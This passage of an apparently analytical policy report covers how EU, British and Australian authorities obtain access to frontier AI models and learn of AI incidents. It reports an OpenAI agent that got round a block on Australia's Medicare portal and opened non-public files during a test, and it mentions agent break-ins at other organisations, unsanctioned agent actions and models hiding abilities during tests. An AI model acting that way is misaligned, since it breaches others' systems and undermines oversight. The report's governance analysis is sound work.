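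The first exception saves money on small updates, but the developer itself compares the two models. A developer that underestimated what a new model could do might also skip the outside test that would have revealed the mistake. The second exception reflects the shortage of evaluators. It could become a loophole if a developer offered so little time or access that no serious group wanted the work. The AI Office could close it by asking which groups the developer approached and what terms it offered.

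Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is the best-known developer that refused to sign. Refusing doesn't exempt it from the Act, and the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information.

### Forty specialists for 27 countries

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July the Commission added 38 people to the Office. Even if all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have had about 80 staff, fewer than the British institute's 100 or so.

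Unlike the British institute, the unit must also check compliance and prepare cases that can survive a challenge in court. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The shared unit is too small, but sharing still takes far fewer specialists than the 1,080 that the 27 members would need if each set up its own unit of 40.

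The Office can get some of its expertise from outside. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and the European Commission says one part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. He will help with model testing and also sits on the scientific panel.

Before August 2026, the Office could access a model only if the developer chose to allow it, no matter how much money and staff the Office had. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access to its models.

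### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. This early notice was useful, but it doesn't show that the Commission passed the warning on to all 27 governments.

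Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers in their dealings with the Office.

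One set of requests covered security, independent outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

It is less clear whether companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. But these were headed "Simple request for information", and under the Act's rules on AI applications, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. The rules on models are separate, and Article 91 lets the Commission require answers from developers. A company that ignored the request because of its heading would be taking a considerable risk.

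In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin relied on the Euronews report and could not confirm it independently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Office had sent requests but did not name the companies.

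Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the AI Office could investigate a released chatbot more easily than a more capable model that escaped from a laboratory. This would be a serious gap, since some of the most dangerous models are unreleased. The Commission could reply that a break-in during testing is evidence of weak security, which also puts the developer's released models at risk. That argument seems reasonable, but it would be harder to make if the company's test laboratory were completely separate from its products.

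The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

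The only known enforcement actions up to late November were requests for information. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Union's leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the means to check those declarations.

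After four months, it is too early to call the system a failure. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. But AI models change much faster than platforms, so if the AI Office takes a year to begin testing a model, most users may already have moved on to its successor.

### What Malta still does for itself

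Malta must still supervise most of the AI applications that Maltese companies and public bodies use. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority leads this work and shares it with the country's data protection commissioner. They oversee high-risk applications, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Much of this work has not started because the Union has postponed many of the duties. From 2 December 2027, for example, certain users must assess how a high-risk application would affect people's rights before they start using it.

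Some high-risk applications also need a certificate from an outside body before anyone can sell them. Each member state approves and monitors the bodies on its own territory, and their certificates are valid throughout the Union. This mutual recognition makes large states depend on small ones. If Malta approved a careless certifier, a German employer could be using software that the certifier should have rejected.

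Malta needs competent staff even though the European Commission tests the models. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states appointing their authorities and giving them enough resources. Malta, with about half a million people, may struggle to find specialists in employment software, credit scoring and medical devices all at once.

National authorities can get three kinds of help under the Act. They can ask the scientific panel for assistance, through the AI Office. They can also use shared testing facilities, because Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" to test products and give national authorities technical advice. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk application because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for that information.

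Suppose the Maltese authorities suspect that a recruitment tool marks down applicants with Maltese surnames. They could test the tool with pairs of applications that differ only in the surname. If the model seemed to be the cause, they could ask the AI Office for the relevant information, which the Office must supply within 30 days. But the Office decides what is relevant, so Malta might receive an answer without the evidence behind it.

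The shared evaluator may not solve the problem of language either. The European Commission's *Article 92* does not require the AI Office to test models in Maltese or Latvian. The Network's joint exercises showed that a model's safeguards can be much weaker in some languages than in English. If the AI Office tests mainly in English, each small member will have to pay for its own language tests or persuade the Office to add them.

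### What countries outside the Union can obtain

Article 39 lets certification bodies in non-member countries do the same work as those in the Union if they meet the Act's standards or equivalent ones and the Union has an agreement with their country. A laboratory in Nairobi, however good, could not qualify without such an agreement. Even with one, it could certify high-risk applications but would gain no right to evaluate frontier models for the AI Office.

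Individual experts have better prospects. The rules reserve at least four-fifths of the panel's seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but people from elsewhere can fill the rest. The European Commission's list includes 11 such experts, from Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States.

Having a national on the panel doesn't give a foreign government access to the panel's confidential information. Cassidy Nelson, the Australian member, is not allowed to pass it to the Australian government, even if it concerns a model that Australian hospitals use. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, but it leaves out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that touches on the Union's strategic interests. A full test report on a frontier model would probably contain a good deal of all three.

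Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality agreement protects it well enough. A non-member that wants the AI Office's findings should therefore negotiate such an agreement before an emergency. It would also need a regulator that could keep the material safe, which may exclude some of the countries that most need the help.

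Without an agreement, a government outside the EU, such as Kenya's, would have to rely on what the Commission makes public. If the Commission restricted or recalled a model, Kenya would hear about it and could suspend its own use. But if the Commission settled the matter privately with the developer, Kenya might never learn about the problem.

### Whether the rules change models sold elsewhere

Non-members might benefit from the Act without seeing any findings, if developers sold the same safer model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One side starts from the Union's data protection law, which led companies to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data. After that, they had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. With AI, however, a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documents and risk assessments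 only to European customers. Producing two sets of paperwork costs little compared with training a model.

The other side points out that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so signatories will probably follow the Code everywhere. The sceptics partly accept this for frontier models, but add that the Union must set its requirements early enough to affect how developers build them.

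Both sides can be right about different kinds of safety measure. Suppose a developer removes information about nerve agents from a model's training data to satisfy the AI Office. Retraining the model with that information would cost a lot and gain few customers, so Kenyans would probably get the safer model too. But if the developer blocks dangerous questions with a separate filter, it can switch the filter on in Latvia and off in Kenya. A Kenyan regulator could check for this by sending the same harmful requests from both countries and comparing the answers.

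A developer might also release a model elsewhere first, while it prepares the documents for Europe. Users in other countries would then encounter the model's faults before the AI Office had finished assessing it. The EU doesn't seem to be relying on its market alone to improve safety abroad. According to Uuk, Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the EU was also seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

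## Britain's interrupted access to American models in 2026

Britain is outside the European Union and has no equivalent of its AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without giving it to the institute, and the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new ones. Access returned in October, at least in part. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and a close alliance with the United States, so a state with neither can hardly count on better treatment.

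### Who could use Mythos in the spring

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. The British institute also tested Mythos and published an assessment the following week. The institute found that Mythos was a significant advance on earlier models but couldn't say with certainty whether it could break into well-defended systems.

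Most of Europe could not assess Claude Mythos because it had no access to the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about it. Only Germany's agency confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic. The agency had learned something about how Mythos worked but had not tested it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with the company, and nobody would say whether the AI Office had access.

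The Decoder says Europe didn't get access because it lacked a testing body as technically skilled as Britain's. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said the Act's duties didn't apply because Anthropic hadn't put Mythos on the European market. But Britain had no legal powers either, so its skill and its contacts with the company more likely explain why it got access.

### The countries in Project Glasswing

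On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It declined to name them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* lists 14 of the countries, which the Financial Times identified.

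| Region | Countries named in the June expansion |
|---|---|
| Western and northern Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Eastern Europe | None |
| South and East Asia | India, Japan, South Korea |
| South-East Asia | None |
| North America, besides the United States | Canada |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand |
| Africa | None |
| Latin America | None |
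| Middle East | None |

At least two countries are missing from this list, though they may just be Britain and the United States. Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network but are not on the list.

Countries outside the scheme can still benefit from it. By late May the first participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says most of the new participants provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. The new participants include Swift, whose messaging system banks around the world use for payments. If Swift repairs a flaw, a bank in Nairobi is safer too. But nobody in the scheme has much reason to examine patient-record software written in Kenya for Kenyan hospitals.

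Membership in Glasswing is also a poor substitute for safety testing. A phone company that belongs to it uses Mythos to look for security flaws in its own network. The company doesn't find out how easily a criminal could get past the model's safeguards, and its government may never see what the company learns.

Later in June, the American government restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that officials feared users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow but complied and suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the restriction after Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered it more early access. A foreign hospital that had built a service on Fable 5 would have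 lost that service because of a dispute between Anthropic and the American government.

### The White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and described it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". So the foreign organisations that had joined Glasswing in June didn't get the new version, and neither did the British institute. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

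Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump in New York on 22 September. During the trip he promoted Britain's AI Security Institute as a leader in global AI safety. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

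A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with events in April, when the British institute tested Mythos Preview while the American agency responsible for critical infrastructure was still waiting for access. It is consistent with the handling of GPT-6 Astra only if American officials had finished their own review before the British began theirs. Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg report, calls the request a change of policy, which seems more accurate.

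The reason is a serious one, because a model that can find flaws in widely used software is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and each new holder is another place from which someone could steal it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. If the US government learns of such a flaw a week before anyone else, it has an extra week to repair its own sites.

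But every other government then has a week less. The British government answered that AI risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. American systems also depend on foreign ones, and British testers often find faults in safeguards that developers then fix for everybody. The American argument supports a short delay during urgent repairs much better than an open-ended one, and no published version of the request sets a time limit.

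On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models" and named one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What is on the record

Much of this story rests on people who wouldn't give their names.

| Claim | Public statements | Anonymous or second-hand reports |
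|---|---|---|
| No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its launch | Anthropic's announcement; a letter to Parliament from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete | None needed |
| The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office | None needed |
| The White House asked developers to hold back new models | None from the White House or the developers | A senior American official and another source, to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg |
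| The White House withdrew the request | None from the White House or the developers | The Telegraph |
| The institute is testing the latest models | Narayan, who named only Gemini 4 Argon | None needed |

The request very probably happened, since officials of both governments confirmed it, but its terms are less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a ban and treats it as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But Politico described a request, and published its report more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government on wider access, so the request and the decision to withhold the model may well be connected. According to Bloomberg, the company gave the institute no explanation.

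The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes De Zoete's letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisations outside the United States had the model. In the quoted passage, he does not say whether the institute had asked for it and been refused.

The length of the interruption depends on which events mark its start and end. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's speech gives 41 days. For Mythos 5.1 itself, the interruption may have lasted even longer, because Narayan didn't say whether the institute had received it. The one model he named came from Google, which Politico didn't list among the companies that received the request. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed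 a wider loss of access.

### Why Britain could not insist

The institute's access has depended on developers' promises since it opened. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to submit new models for testing. By May 2024, a committee of MPs was worried by accounts that the institute had been unable to get access to some of these models, Computer Weekly reported. Wired-Gov quotes the committee's chair calling for the next government to name any developer that didn't submit its models.

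Two years later the law had not changed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. It says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

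A British test therefore needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the American government's tolerance. Parliament could pass a law compelling an unwilling developer to share its model, but it can't overrule the White House. If American export rules forbade a company to share a model and British law required it, the company would have to break one of them, and most of its offices, staff and computers are in the United States.

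Britain regained its access in October through a kind of lobbying that few small states could manage. Narayan credited talks with the American government and the developers, including a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

### Moves to legislate since October

Narayan promised in his speech on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

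A week later, on 19 October, the government did propose a power, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. Smith opposes the clause and may be interpreting it as broadly as possible. The government has described its purpose more narrowly, as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, and has left the details to later regulations.

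According to Smith, the clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. That would apply to models already in use in Britain, but it would do little to enable testing before release, and probably nothing for a model like Mythos 5.1 that no British company could obtain. A month after the government tabled the amendment, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

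The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the plan. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and delay or prohibit a release. The institute would supply the technical evidence. This division seems sensible, because developers may speak more freely to scientists who can't fine them. But the government doesn't have to adopt the committee's proposals.

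Burnham has put more effort into diplomacy. On 30 November he told MPs that he wanted the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. One aim would be to let independent experts check how developers manage risks (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists all the aims). He also offered companies the institute's help in evaluating their models, though they can decline it. The United States is a G20 member, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

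### What a third state inherits

Suppose that Ghana has no institute and relies on British findings. Anthropic or the talks between London and Washington could end its supply of evidence, though Ghana has no agreement with the company and no part in the talks. Ghana would also depend on Britain's restored access to the models. When Bloomberg asked how long that access would last, Narayan, the British minister, didn't call it permanent and said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

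The losses add up along the way. Say that developers agree to a British test for 90 models in every 100, that Washington allows nine-tenths of those tests, and that Britain passes on its findings from eight-tenths of the tests it carries out. Ghana then receives findings on

100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 65 models.

These rates are invented. For the remaining 35 models, Ghana hears nothing. In about 10 cases the developer refused, in 9 Washington stopped the test, and in 16 Britain tested the model but did not share the findings. Britain might have withheld them because they were dull or alarming. A ministry in Accra can't tell these cases apart, and an official in a hurry could easily take the silence to mean the British had found no problem.

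This is plausible because Narayan didn't list the models under test. The public learned from the press and Anthropic's announcement that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. A less famous model could go untested without the press noticing.

Britain could fix this part of the problem cheaply by publishing a list, updated on the day each major model comes out, that states whether the institute tested the model before release and, if not, whether it had asked to. The list needn't reveal any findings, and waiting until release day would keep developers' plans confidential. In 2024 MPs asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Foreign governments would probably gain more from the list than Britain's, which can ask its own institute. The main obstacle is that a developer might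 resent the publicity and become less willing to cooperate.

New British powers might not help Ghana much. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government also wants to use the cyber bill to restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, and the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If the limit covers what British inspectors learn about AI models, Latvia could receive their findings but Ghana, Kenya, Singapore and Japan could not.

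Like private auditors, the British institute needs developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to go easy on them in public. It doesn't seem to have done so, since it published an account of Mythos 5 agents taking unsanctioned actions during tests. A few weeks later, it didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. No public evidence connects the two events, and no other foreign organisation got access either, which suggests a different cause. But a state that reads British reports should know that the institute risks losing developers' goodwill by publishing them.

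### Ways to secure access

A legal right to test is the most direct remedy, and the AI Office already has one for models on the European market. Such a right would let Britain require testing from a developer that was merely reluctant, and the developer could tell its shareholders that it had no choice. But Caroli's explanation of Europe's exclusion in April applies here too. A right tied to a market is of little use for testing a model that its developer never offers there. Under the EU's guidelines, a model used only internally can still count as on the market if it is essential to a service sold in the Union, but this doesn't cover every internal model.

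A government could instead make testing a condition of sale. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate even before a dispute, because refusing a test would lose them customers, but new models may arrive later. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but Britain has no law on frontier models, so something else must account for part of the delay. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better rough guide to the effect of the EU's stricter rules, though it could also have other causes.

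Conditions of sale work best for states with large markets. A developer might leave Ghana out rather than prepare a test for it, and Ghanaian defenders would then lack a model that attackers abroad could still use against them. A small state would do better to accept any competent foreign test, so that complying takes the developer almost no extra work, or to set the condition jointly with its neighbours.

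Relying on several testers protects a state against one tester's mistakes and against a dispute between one institute and one company. It would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because every foreign institute was shut out at once. To guard against that, a state needs at least one source inside the United States that can publish. CAISI can't publish at present, which leaves non-profits such as METR, whose access depends on the developers. A ministry that read reports from both METR and the British institute would at least be unlikely to lose both for the same reason.

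Once a model is on public sale, a foreign institute can test it like any other customer, unless Washington bars foreign users as it did in June. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. By the time Politico reported the White House request, anyone in London could have started testing them. But the results would come after the first users had run into the models' faults, and the testers would have to work with the safeguards switched on. A thorough test finished in November is early enough for a ministry deciding whether to buy a model next spring, but too late for one worried about attackers who start using it on release day.

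The institute already did much of its work this way. The Decoder reported in April that it had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should now depend less on early access and do more other work, such as researching how to identify and trace AI agents. They also want the national accreditation service to certify British testing firms that meet standards the institute helps to set. A foreign government could then hire a certified firm to test its own applications without anyone's permission, though the firm would have no better claim to unreleased models than the institute has.

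Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a tester who has downloaded it. Ghana, for example, could test one in Twi, keep a copy and repeat the test a year later. The Commons committee expects such models to spread quickly because they are cheap and easy to get, and notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of them. The models a poorer state can test most freely may therefore also be the ones its citizens use.

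However, the committee lists open release among the dangers because a developer can't recall a model that people have copied. The committee wants stronger safeguards before any such release, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. So although an open model is easier to check than a closed one, any danger the check finds is harder to fix. Ghana also couldn't learn anything about Mythos 5.1 from a good result for an open model. An attacker might one day steal Mythos 5.1 and use it against a Ghanaian bank.

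## How warning reached Australia after an AI agent entered a government portal

A model can do harm abroad while still inside its developer's laboratory, before any foreign institute could have tested it. The affected state then depends on someone telling it what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia belongs to the Network, has its own AI safety institute and shares intelligence with the United States, but it learned of the break-in almost 12 weeks later, from an email to a public inbox.

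During an internal test, OpenAI set the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent visited a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. When it was blocked from some information, it found a way round the block and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI described these as aggregate statistics and internal file names. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information.

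### Ninety-seven days

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence of events in Australian time, which puts the break-in early on 19 June. It was still 18 June in the United States, and Albanese uses that date. The table also includes the dates of OpenAI's first contacts with ministers and officials, which come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

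| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| Early September | Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, meets OpenAI's Sam Altman, who doesn't mention it | about 76 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
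| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and electronic intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator have now heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
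| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Nobody seems to have known about the agent's entry for up to 54 days. OpenAI then kept the news to itself for at least 29 days, and the Australian government took another 14 to announce it. Better handling by the government could have shortened the delay by about a week, while OpenAI could have shortened it by a month.

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company apologised for the incident and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a full account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian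 inquiry on breaches* (2026).

In OpenAI's defence, it wrote to the inbox Services Australia had set up for reports of security flaws, as an independent researcher would have, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI was reporting what its own model had done, and it had better contacts than an independent researcher would. It had launched a national programme with Australian partners in December 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), and its chief executive had met Marles a week before the email.

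The agency was slow too. Its security operations centre works around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day, so the email waited more than 35 hours. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that attackers now exploit a new flaw within about 10 hours of its detection. Services Australia also left OpenAI's offer of evidence unanswered for 12 days.

### What the public still doesn't know

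Nobody has established publicly whether Altman knew about the incident when he met Marles. The published timeline also doesn't explain why Services Australia missed the break-in for 12 weeks, or whether its own records would have revealed it.

The accounts of what else the agent did don't quite agree. In September Marles said its contacts with three other government sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". But according to Information Age's December timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. OpenAI has since told the government about a sixth Australian site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

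The government commissioned a rapid review and published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, but withheld the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place", which is hard to assess without the findings.

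The police haven't investigated. They told the parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### Why Australia's partners gave no earlier warning

The Australian advocacy group Good Ancestors (2025) told the government that the lack of a national AI safety institute was limiting its understanding of AI's cyber risks. Australia set one up soon afterwards. But no Australian law required OpenAI to report the incident to the institute, which learned of it nine days after the email, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. The government planned to rely on its existing crisis arrangements for major AI incidents, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

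The Australian institute has an agreement with its British counterpart, but the British institute tests models that developers choose to submit, and this agent was running inside OpenAI. Nothing on the public record suggests that OpenAI told the British institute about the Medicare incident before it told Australia. If it didn't, the British institute had nothing to pass on, whatever the terms of the agreement.

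The Five Eyes alliance warned Australia, but only in general terms. Around 23 June, a few days after the break-in, the five countries' cyber agencies issued a joint warning about AI-driven attacks, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026). Cyber Daily lists the five steps they urged, including patching software faster and dealing with old systems that attackers can easily exploit.

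Before the break-in, the government had warned departments, in an advisory under its Protective Security Policy Framework, that frontier AI made old systems more dangerous. In an annex, the Signals Directorate told them to replace or isolate such systems, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. This was good general advice for the owners of the Medicare portal, a legacy system, but Australia didn't act on it in time. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site only after the agent had been inside.

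An ally could have given Australia a specific warning only if it knew about the break-in, and even the American government may not have known. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), which was 12 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident. Ryan said that they had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases and that it had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). American intelligence agencies might have learned of the incident another way, but there is no public evidence that they did.

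### How allies share intelligence

The members of Five Eyes share a great deal of secret material under strict rules. For example, an American agency that discovers a criminal group using AI to steal hospital records might write a report and mark which countries may read it. If Australia is one of them, its officials can read the report, but under a rule called originator control, they need American permission to pass it to anyone else, including the hospitals.

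If more people need the warning, the agency writes a second version that leaves out how it got the information. It might tell a hospital to update a program by Friday without saying why. This protects the source, because if the criminals learned how the Americans had found them, they would change their methods and the warnings would stop. But the hospital then has to decide how much to trust a warning without seeing the evidence.

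The recipient of such a warning can sometimes check it. Services Australia's testers confirmed the flaw in the portal within four days of reading the email, a week before the agency contacted OpenAI. They could do this because the agency controlled the portal. If an ally warned Australia that a model hides its abilities during tests, Australian officials could not confirm it without access to the model.

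A warning can save a small state far more than it costs to send. Only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done, so no government could have done the search that uncovered the Medicare incident. Another report from Bot Mutiny puts the cost of reviewing the agents' activity at over $500,000 a day. At that rate, a month's review costs about $15 million, roughly CAISI's annual working budget. Once OpenAI had found the incident, it only had to send an email to tell the victim.

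A state outside the alliance has no right to even the shortened version. If the agent had broken into a Ghanaian health portal and American officials had heard about it, Ghana would have learned of it only if those officials chose to tell it. They might well have, because a warning about one old website would reveal few secrets. But Ghana couldn't have counted on that, and an alliance that failed to warn its own member in time is unlikely to have warned an outsider any sooner. Belonging to another alliance doesn't guarantee a timely warning either, as Estonia found when it was warned late about its identity cards.

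### Networks of cyber-incident teams

Most countries have a national team that deals with computer break-ins, usually called a CERT or CSIRT. These teams belong to networks that are much easier to join than Five Eyes. The largest, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), has several hundred members in more than 100 countries. Africa and the Asia-Pacific also have regional networks. A new team generally needs existing members to vouch for it, but its country doesn't need a military alliance with theirs.

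The sender still decides who may see a message, using colour labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means only the people addressed may read it. Amber lets them share it with people in their organisation and its clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows anyone to read it. Because the messages are usually unclassified, a technician in Accra can act on one the same day without a security clearance. If the technician's team can't confirm a reported flaw, it can ask a more experienced team abroad for help.

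But no incident team has to share anything with the other members, and a sender with a real secret won't tell hundreds of teams. Five Eyes is better suited to sharing secret intelligence about an attacker, while incident teams are better at getting a fix to everyone who needs it. For a poorer state worried about its old government websites, the fix is usually more useful.

These networks could have saved Australia some time in the last stage of the warning. If OpenAI had written to the Signals Directorate's cyber centre, which takes incident reports for the whole country, the news could have avoided the five days it spent inside Services Australia. A report to Ghana's national team could have saved time in the same way. But neither country would have heard before September, because no network can make a developer report an incident. General advice spreads more freely. *Risks of AI misalignment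 to Australian organisations*, an alert from the cyber centre, is open to readers in any country.

### Developers that warn one another

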